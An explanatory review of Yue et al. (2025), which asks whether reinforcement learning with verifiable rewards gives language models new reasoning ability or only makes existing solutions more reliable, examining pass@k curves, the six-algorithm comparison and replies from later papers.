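# Yue et al. (2025): does reinforcement learning let a language model solve problems its base model cannot?

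## What did the paper ask, and what does pass@k measure?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up, and usually went ahead, when each had tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that current training of this kind makes a model quicker to reach solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

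### Training on checked answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this randomness, the same model may produce a right solution and a wrong one to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it draw less likely ones more often.

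A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Such a model already solves some mathematics problems some of the time. Each problem has a probability p that a single sampled solution ends in the correct answer. The dispute over the paper is largely about how reinforcement learning affects p for each problem.

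Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a way of raising p. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training methods for open language models. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each output with a second neural network that has learned to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the output. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the code against tests. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't score the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

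Training then tries to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E_x [ E_y [ r(x, y) ] ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a problem from the training set and y for a solution the model samples for it. Since r is either 0 or 1, the inner average is p for that problem, and J is the model's average accuracy with one attempt per problem. A 2% chance on a hard problem therefore adds 0.02 to the sum, however many attempts a user might later make. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the logarithm of p, which maximum-likelihood training would raise, into a series with one term for success within one attempt, another for success within two, and so on. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and the terms it drops matter most when p is small.

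Most of the trained models in the paper come from an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem GRPO samples a group of G solutions, scores them, and gives solution i an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. In a group of eight with one correct solution, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct solution gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With four correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. With none correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model gets no direct signal from the group about that problem.

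### The comparison with Go

Reinforcement learning is known for producing programs that find strategies nobody taught them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a Go program that started from random play and trained only on games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They wrote that it developed unconventional strategies and discovered "new knowledge" of the game.

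Many people expected something similar from language models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) supported this expectation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, applied GRPO directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and a required format. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek called this "self-evolution" and hypothesized that unrestricted reinforcement learning would help new reasoning abilities emerge.

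But a jump in average accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have made the model reliable on problems it already solved about one time in six. Average accuracy cannot distinguish between the two. In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues recalled move 37, which AlphaGo found on its own, and asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo Moment".

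### How pass@k works

To tell the explanations apart, the authors needed a measure that gives a model credit for rare successes. They took one from research on code generation. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p_i is the chance of a correct answer to problem i in one attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and so

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

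At k = 1 this is ordinary average accuracy.

Nobody can observe p_i directly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is right, but the result jumps about from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n of answers, counted the c correct ones, and computed

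1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the proportion of all possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model writes 10 answers and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of them, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those miss both correct answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Plugging the observed 20% success rate into the formula with powers would have given 0.67. That shortcut comes out too low on average, which is why Chen and colleagues avoided it.

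Yue and colleagues used the same estimator, with n equal to the largest k on each curve, which was 128 on several mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024. At the right-hand end of a curve, where k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is as noisy as drawing k answers once and checking whether any is correct. The right-hand ends of the curves matter most to the paper's argument and are also the noisiest part. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem solved or missed by chance moves the last point by 3.3 percentage points.

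Pass@k is the model's chance of solving a problem within k attempts, averaged over all the problems. Researchers often call it "coverage", which can suggest that each problem is either within a model's range or outside it. For this reason, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes it as an average success rate instead.

### How two curves can cross

A trained model can be far better than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, and worse when each gets fifty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the base model solves each with probability 0.05 per attempt. The trained model solves 80 of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other 20.

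| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80.0% |
| 31 | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The trained model's curve flattens almost immediately, because the model nearly always solves the 80 problems it can do within two or three attempts and never solves the rest. The base model's curve keeps rising and overtakes the trained model's at k = 32. The value of k where this happens is called the crossover.

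Greater reliability alone could not produce this crossover. If training had raised p on some problems and lowered it on none, the trained model would match or beat the base model at every k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proves the slightly more general result that if one model solves at least as many problems as another at every level of reliability, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. So if a crossover is not just sampling noise, training made some problems harder for the model.

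The base model can overtake the trained model even if training taught the trained model to solve new problems. Suppose the base model in the example can never solve five of the 100 problems, and those five are among the 80 the trained model has mastered. The base model still overtakes the trained model, at k = 36 instead of 32, because pass@k compares only how many problems the two models solve, not which ones. To claim that training added nothing, Yue et al. needed further evidence, which they looked for by comparing the sets of solved problems and the models' reasoning.

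Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training could push a problem's success rate from 5% to zero even though the checker never rewards a wrong answer. With eight samples per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used in their own controlled training runs, a problem with p = 0.05 yields no correct solution in 66.3% of groups. At p = 0.01 the figure is 92.3%, and at p = 0.002 it is 98.4%. In these silent groups, the problem supplies no training signal, but updates from easier problems still change the parameters that all problems share. The rare correct solution can therefore become rarer still before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. Zhou presents this as an idealised model and does not claim that GRPO must behave this way. The model makes the invented example less artificial, since an evaluation with 1,024 samples can easily find solutions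 that a training group of eight would almost always miss.

### Potential, and the price of finding it

Pass@k can't be used to choose an answer, because computing it requires already knowing which of the k answers are right. Practical systems need another way to choose. Majority voting takes the most common final answer, and best-of-N uses a separate scorer to pick one of N candidates. These methods can solve far fewer problems than pass@k counts as solved. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled a small Llama model repeatedly on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest gain from majority voting or a learned scorer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

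Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to measure a model's potential rather than its practical use. They count a problem as within the model's potential scope if any of k samples is correct, and they reason that if training extended this scope, the model would solve more problems within k samples. Majority voting would have hidden the problems that a model solves only occasionally. On the invented benchmark, it would reject a correct answer that the base model gives 5% of the time if any wrong answer appears 6% of the time.

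An obvious objection to this choice is that any answer will turn up with enough samples. Brown and colleagues had already noted that a model will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples if it gives every sequence some non-zero probability. Random typing would too, so on this view we learn little about the model from a high score at large k.

A question-and-answer page accompanying *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares sampling from a base model with typing at random. Random typing with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens would produce a particular 200-token solution about once in 10^895 attempts. Base models produced correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a laboratory to run. According to the page, what training can do also depends on how likely a solution is. Reinforcement learning might find one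 that turns up once in 10,000 or 100,000 samples, but is very unlikely to find one that turns up once in 10 billion.

That seems right as an answer to the random typist, but the choice of k also determines how rare a success can be and still count. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to report Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves at a rate of at least τ. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with more weight near zero as k grows. At k = 128, the average τ under this weighting is below 1%. On the invented benchmark, with τ set at 20%, the trained model scores 80% and the base model scores zero. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps pass@k but stops at k = 32, on the grounds that larger budgets give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. A study of the invented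 benchmark that stopped there would find the base model ahead only at the last measurement, by 0.6 points.

How much a large k inflates a weak model's score depends on the task. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, and its score on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On competitive programming problems, every Pythia model they tried stayed at zero with the same number of attempts. Yue and colleagues used far fewer attempts in their main comparisons, included coding benchmarks, and read some of the mathematical reasoning by hand to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. Pass@k at large k is a fair test of what a model can solve in a given number of attempts, but it is a poor guide to what a user would get from one query, and Yue and colleagues did not present it as one.

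### An earlier result from DeepSeek

*DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported a similar pattern. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions with the same model after further training with GRPO, using MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under majority voting but did not raise pass@k. The paper suggested that the gain came from making the model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

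They also guessed at the cause. Their training used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a plain sampling method, which they thought gave the model little chance to find anything new. The setting was not quite RLVR, since the reward came from a learned scoring model and not from a program that checks answers. With one model and two benchmarks, the result could easily have been specific to that training setup.

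Yue and colleagues acknowledge this precedent, along with a 2025 study by Dang and colleagues that found that pass@k fell on GSM8K in a model with half a billion parameters. Their contribution was to test how general the pattern is. For mathematics, they started reinforcement learning from base models so that earlier fine-tuning could not affect the comparison. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For code and problems with images, they followed common practice and started from models that had already been fine-tuned. They also trained one base model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base model, and compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning.

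## Where do base models overtake RL-trained ones, and by how much?

Yue and colleagues mostly tested trained models that other groups had already released, so their work was mainly sampling. They drew many answers from each trained model and from its starting model, then plotted pass@k for both. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. In most tests, an answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

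Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, and left out worked examples so that the base model could not pick up any reasoning from them. Researchers usually include a few, because without them a base model often ignores the requested format or writes nonsense. Leaving them out probably lowers the base model's score most at k = 1, since a checker may miss a correct answer in the wrong place. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning at k = 1 may therefore come from better formatting. Formatting matters much less at large k, because a single readable correct answer is enough.

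### Mathematics

The main mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to base models. The project trained them on problems from GSM8K and the MATH training set, with a reward based only on correctness. Yue and colleagues tested the project's Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), Minerva (university-level quantitative questions), OlympiadBench, and two American competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

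The trained models started ahead on all six benchmarks, but the base models caught up and then passed them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues give a figure for only one of these later leads, on Minerva, where the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128, the largest k on that benchmark. A lead on Minerva is more convincing than one on AIME because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a model with many attempts can sometimes hit by luck, whereas many Minerva answers have more complicated forms.

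Yue and colleagues also tested two models known for strong AIME 2024 scores, Oat-Zero-7B (trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and DAPO-32B, in case SimpleRL-Zoo's training was too weak to teach anything new. The RL-trained model led by nearly 30% at k = 1, but the base model still overtook it at larger k. So a large initial gain doesn't prevent a crossover, although the AIME curves are noisy at the largest values of k.

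### Code and images

The code and image experiments started from fine-tuned models rather than true base models, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable and less effective in these areas.

The first coding model, CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 832 steps on 12,000 problems from LeetCode and TACO. The main test was LiveCodeBench v5, with 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and the others were HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On their project page, Yue and colleagues report that training raised pass@1, but that the trained model's pass@k curve had levelled off by k = 128 while the starting model's still had room to rise. Code is also their best reply to the worry that correct answers are lucky, since a wrong program will very rarely pass a full set of tests.

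DeepCoder-14B was the strongest openly available RL-trained coding model that Yue et al. could find. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Yue et al. allowed both models responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The trend across the coding tests matched the one in mathematics.

For problems with images, Yue and colleagues themselves trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, on a set of geometry problems called Geometry3K. They tested it on MathVista and MathVision after removing the multiple-choice questions, which a model could guess. Again the trained model led at small k, and the starting model covered more problems at large k.

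These results make it unlikely that the crossover is specific to mathematics. They are weaker evidence about base models, because the starting models were already fine-tuned. DeepCoder is the clearest case. Its starting model learned much of its reasoning from a stronger teacher model, so the comparison shows how reinforcement learning changed that reasoning rather than what it can do with a model that has only been pretrained.

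### Six algorithms on the same problems

Released models differ in training data, algorithm and length of training. To separate the effects of these, Yue and colleagues ran their own training on one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and kept only those whose answers a program can check, using 2,000 for training and 821 for testing. They also tested on MATH500, which comes from a different source.

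Yue et al. reimplemented six algorithms in one software framework. The algorithms differ mainly in the baseline against which they compare each solution's reward. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, GRPO uses the average reward of all sampled solutions to the same problem, and RLOO uses the average of the other solutions to that problem. ReMax uses the reward of the model's most likely answer, and Reinforce++ uses the average over a whole batch. DAPO modifies GRPO, partly by discarding problems whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. Each training step used 128 problems, with eight solutions sampled per problem at temperature 1.0.

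All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training set pass@1 | Test set pass@1 | MATH500 pass@1 | Training set pass@256 | Test set pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
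| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 96.4 |

Yue et al. state in the abstract that base models achieve higher pass@k when k is large. But in this table, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ also finish slightly ahead on the Omni-MATH test set, and Reinforce++ is ahead even on the training set.

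On MATH500, where each problem is worth 0.2 points, the trained models solved only one to six more problems than the base model. On the 821-problem test set, PPO and RLOO were ahead by one problem and Reinforce++ by about five. A problem that a model solves once in a few hundred attempts can count as solved or unsolved by chance, and a handful of such problems could produce or erase these leads. The base model also failed on only 19 MATH500 problems, which leaves little room for improvement. The base model might still overtake the trained models beyond k = 256.

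Even so, the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning always reduces coverage. After this amount of training, accuracy on MATH500 had more than doubled and coverage had barely changed. The deficits on the Omni-MATH test set are somewhat larger than the leads, at about 7 problems for GRPO, 13 for ReMax and 17 for DAPO, but still small compared with the nine-point gap on Minerva.

The six algorithms also don't show a simple trade-off between coverage and accuracy. DAPO would fit one, with the highest pass@1 on the training set and the lowest pass@256 on the test set. But ReMax has the lowest pass@1 on every set and is also among the weaker algorithms at k = 256, while Reinforce++ does well on both measures.

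### The sampling efficiency gap

If the base model can solve 69.1% of the test problems within 256 attempts, an ideal training method might turn those rare successes into reliable ones and reach 69.1% with a single attempt. Yue and colleagues measure the distance from this ideal with the sampling efficiency gap:

gap = base model's pass@256 − trained model's pass@1

For GRPO on the Omni-MATH test set, this gap is 69.1 − 25.1 = 44.0 points. The table gives 42.3 for PPO, 45.3 for ReMax, 41.0 for RLOO, 41.1 for Reinforce++ and 42.6 for DAPO. The paper's text gives the range as 43.9 for GRPO to 42.6 for RLOO, but 42.6 is DAPO's value in the table, and RLOO's is 41.0. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since every algorithm leaves a gap of more than 40 points on this test set.

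The gap is quite different on other problem sets, ranging from 35.8 points for DAPO to 42.8 for ReMax on the training set, and from 20.6 to 22.7 on MATH500. Yue and colleagues conclude from the test-set figures that existing methods are far from optimal and that new algorithms or entirely new approaches may be necessary. The first conclusion seems right, because a model that solves a quarter of the problems at the first attempt has plenty of room to improve if its base model can solve more than two thirds of them within 256 attempts.

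But the gap between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1 doesn't measure how much a better algorithm could gain. Its size depends on the choice of 256, because the base model's pass@k keeps rising with k while the trained model's pass@1 stays fixed. It also includes correct final answers that the base model reached by faulty reasoning, which no one would want training to make reliable. Treating the base model's score as an upper bound is also only a working assumption, and the trained models' small leads at k = 256 cast some doubt on it.

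### Longer training

The GRPO row in the table gives results for the model after 150 training steps. When Yue and colleagues continued the run to 450 steps, the loss of coverage became much clearer.

| GRPO training | Training set pass@1 | Test set pass@1 | MATH500 pass@1 | Training set pass@256 | Test set pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
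| 150 steps | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

On the test set, the RL-trained model's pass@256 fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450, while the base model scored 69.1%. The gap at step 450 is about 42 of 821 problems, too many to explain by a few lucky or unlucky samples. On MATH500, the RL-trained model solved five more problems than the base model early in training but four fewer later. Its pass@1 rose at every stage on all three sets.

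Coverage fell even on the training problems. By step 450, the RL-trained model solved about 58 fewer of the 2,000 problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, although training had rewarded every correct answer it sampled. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that reinforcement learning keeps adding solvable problems as training continues. It fits better with the previous section's explanation, that updates from easier problems make rare solutions to harder ones less likely.

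The same figures suggest overfitting, meaning that the model was adapting to its particular training problems instead of improving in general. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training set but by only 3.2 on the test set. The training set had only 2,000 problems and each step used 128, so 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through it. A run of the same length on a much larger and more varied set might lose less coverage, but this experiment doesn't measure how much less. It does show that the size of the loss depends on how long training goes on, so comparing a base model with one trained model captures the loss at only one point in training. In this run, a comparison at step 150 would have made reinforcement learning look almost harmless.

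### More samples, a KL penalty and matched entropy

Yue and colleagues tried three changes that might have explained the loss or prevented it.

Yue et al. first raised the number of solutions sampled per problem during training from 8 to 32. With more samples, training should find and reinforce rare correct solutions more often. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A modest improvement is plausible because quadrupling the samples helps with moderately hard problems but does little for the hardest ones, which are the ones that matter at large k. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, going from 8 to 32 samples cuts the chance that no sample is correct from 66% to 19%. If it solves the problem 0.2% of the time, that chance drops only from 98% to 94%.

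Another possible explanation was that training had moved the model too far from its starting point. A common remedy is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The main runs left it out so as not to hold learning back. When Yue and colleagues added it with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. This is surprising, since a model that stays closer to its base model would be expected to keep more of the base model's range. They tested only one coefficient, which is too little to say that KL penalties harm coverage in general.

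The last check was whether lower entropy explains the narrowing. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning usually lowers it, which makes repeated attempts more alike, so a large k adds less variety. Yue and colleagues made sampling from the trained model more random by raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

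However, matching entropy is a rather crude test. A higher temperature flattens the choice at every token, including tokens where only one continuation is correct, and it may not bring back a whole approach to a problem that training has made unlikely. The result rules out raising the temperature as a simple fix, but a loss of variety among whole solutions could still explain the gap with the base model.

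Yue and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.6 because both models performed best there, so the setting probably doesn't put either at a disadvantage. When they tested several temperatures, the base model's performance dropped above 1.0, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable.

### A near-frontier model

The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2025. On their project page, Yue and colleagues acknowledged that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. They said they were working on a comparison of DeepSeek-V3's base model with R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

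The October 2025 version of the paper (v3) includes a test of another large model, Mistral's Magistral Medium. The November 2025 version (v5) omits this test, but the slides for the NeurIPS talk still include it. Magistral Medium was a useful model to test because Mistral had trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning from another model. It was also close to the best reasoning models at its release. Its starting model was Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, so this comparison too was with a fine-tuned model rather than a true base model.

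Mistral trained its model on a larger scale than the Omni-MATH runs. According to *Magistral*, the company's report on the model, Mistral started with about 700,000 mathematics problems, kept 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard, and added 35,000 programming problems. As the model improved, Mistral gave it harder problems and let it write longer answers. It also loosened GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise the probability of an unlikely token, so that rare but useful steps could gain more probability.

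In the v3 test, the trained model was well ahead at k = 1 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and the gap narrowed as k grew. In their talk, Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that their conclusion "currently holds for highly capable, near-frontier reasoning models".

The evidence that base models overtake trained ones is weaker for Magistral Medium than in the earlier tests. A narrowing gap does not show that the curves cross. Pass@k cannot exceed 100%, so two rising curves will tend to converge near the top whether or not training has reduced the range of problems the model can solve. If the curves only meet, the result counts against a large gain in coverage but provides no evidence of a loss. The slides state more carefully than the abstract that, at large k, the pass@k of trained models does not surpass that of base models. The Magistral Medium result fits this wording better than it fits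 the claim that base models come out ahead.

Mistral's measurements also show a larger gain at k = 1 than the one in v3. In *Magistral*, accuracy with one attempt rises from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 and from 21.2% to 64.9% on AIME 2025. With majority voting over 64 answers, the trained model leads by 90.0% to 43.4% on AIME 2024, almost the same margin as with one attempt, and by 83.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, a wider margin. The starting model may well produce a correct answer at least once in 64 attempts on many of these problems, but on most of them its most common answer is wrong.

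## Was the RL-trained model's reasoning already in the base model, and does distillation differ?

Pass@k doesn't show which problems a model solves, so Yue and colleagues also compared the solved problems one by one, read some of the reasoning behind correct answers, and measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's reasoning. They concluded that all the reasoning paths the trained model used were already in the base model, and that distillation differs because it brings in reasoning from outside.

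### Which problems each model solved

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Yue et al. sorted problems by whether Qwen2.5-7B, its SimpleRL-Zoo version, both or neither had solved them at least once.

| Solved by | AIME 2024 (k = 1,024) | MATH500 (k = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| RL-trained model only | 0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

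On AIME 2024, the base model solved all 19 problems that the trained model solved, plus four more. On MATH500, the base model alone solved 18 problems and the trained model alone solved five. Yue et al. also listed the solved problems in a stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench, where both models solved the same 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one, number 430. They accurately describe the trained model's set on AIME as "nearly a subset" of the base model's, but the summary of their analysis omits "nearly".

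Some of these differences are probably chance. If two equally good models each solve a problem once in 200 attempts on average, each has a 47% chance of solving it within 128, so they will disagree about it half the time. But chance disagreements should split evenly between the models. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would happen by chance in about one in 100 comparisons, and a split of 4 to 0 in about one in eight. So the MATH500 figures are decent evidence that training put some problems out of reach, while the AIME figures alone are weak evidence. The five problems that only the trained model solved may be real gains or luck, and it would take more samples to tell.

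Yue and colleagues also plotted how often each model solved each Minerva problem. After training, more problems had accuracy close to 1 and fewer had accuracy around 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had accuracy of exactly 0. We would expect this pattern if training made the model reliable on most of the problems it had solved only some of the time, but stopped it from solving some of the others.

However, this comparison is a fairly easy test for the base model. SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models on GSM8K and MATH, and a model trained on problems its base model can often solve has little opportunity to learn anything the base model can't already do.

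### Problems that took thousands of samples

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used a more demanding training set. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems. They raised the limit on answer length in stages and moved to harder problems as the model improved. They then gave the starting model and the trained model 64 attempts each at every AIME 2024 problem. By their count, the trained model solved three problems that the starting model failed every time.

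Yue and colleagues count four such problems and responded by drawing more samples from the starting model. It solved problems 14, 29 and 30 within 1,024 samples and problem 3 after 5,120. They published an example of correct reasoning for each problem. These examples were necessary because random guessing would produce the correct answer to an AIME problem about five times in 5,120 tries.

The reply proves that 64 attempts are too few to call a problem unsolvable, but not that training contributed little. A model that solves a problem once in 5,120 attempts has only a 1.2% chance of solving it within 64. The trained model did solve it within 64, so training very probably made that solution many times more likely. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the starting model gets, and researchers have to fix that number beforehand. Otherwise they could keep sampling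 until the starting model succeeds, and no result could count against the claim that it already had the reasoning.

The reply also covers only mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, Chen and colleagues found 30 problems in version 5 and 23 in version 6 that the starting model failed in all 64 attempts and the trained model solved. When they extended the version 6 test to 1,024 attempts, the trained model kept a lead of roughly 10 points throughout, which lucky guesses can hardly explain on coding problems.

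This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' result for DeepCoder, which also started from a distilled model but showed the usual crossover. The quality of the training problems may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues examined DeepCoder's training set and found incorrect programs that passed all its selected tests. When they mixed unfiltered problems from such sources into their own training, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly midway through. However, the two comparisons also differ in model size and much of the training recipe, so this explanation is a guess.

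### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought.

For AIME 2024, Yue et al. first removed problems that a model could guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning and dropped a problem if the model was occasionally right, in fewer than 5% of attempts. This left 18 of the 30 problems. They then read every chain that led to a correct answer on the hardest of these, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model had solved seven. They set one aside as ambiguous because the reasoning skipped steps, and found a correct chain for five of the other six. The trained model had solved six, with a correct chain for four. The criterion is reasonable because one correct chain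 is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, but six problems are very few.

It also matters how strictly the reader marks. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct responses, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem concerns 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own candy hearts. Exactly 437 own two of these things and 234 own three. The number X who own all four satisfies

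900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

where 2,024 is the total number of things owned. The two middle terms add up to 905, which leaves 1,119 − 3X and gives X = 73. After two failed attempts, the model sets up this equation correctly but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so their difference is still 1,119 and the answer still comes out as 73. One reader might accept the solution because the method is right, and another might reject it because the working is wrong.

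Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to check reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as correct only if both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct. It applies the same estimator as pass@k to this stricter count. Suppose a model writes 1,024 responses to a problem, eight reach the correct final answer, and only one of those eight does so through valid reasoning. The estimated chance of at least one correct response in 128 attempts is 66% under pass@k and 12.5% under CoT-Pass@K.

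There were too many chains for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B checked each chain for errors three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the three verdicts to be favourable. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version.

Under ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues: the base model caught up with the trained model and even overtook it as k increased. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model cannot have memorised its answers. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 the benefit was less apparent, because the base model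 could solve most problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, since DAPO's training used mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Some of the base model's rejected solutions are plainly bad. On one AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus, it assumed the shape was a square and still got the right answer, 480. On an AIME 2025 problem, it wrote a Python program that would not have solved the problem. Nothing ran the program, but the model stated that its output was 259, which was also the right answer.

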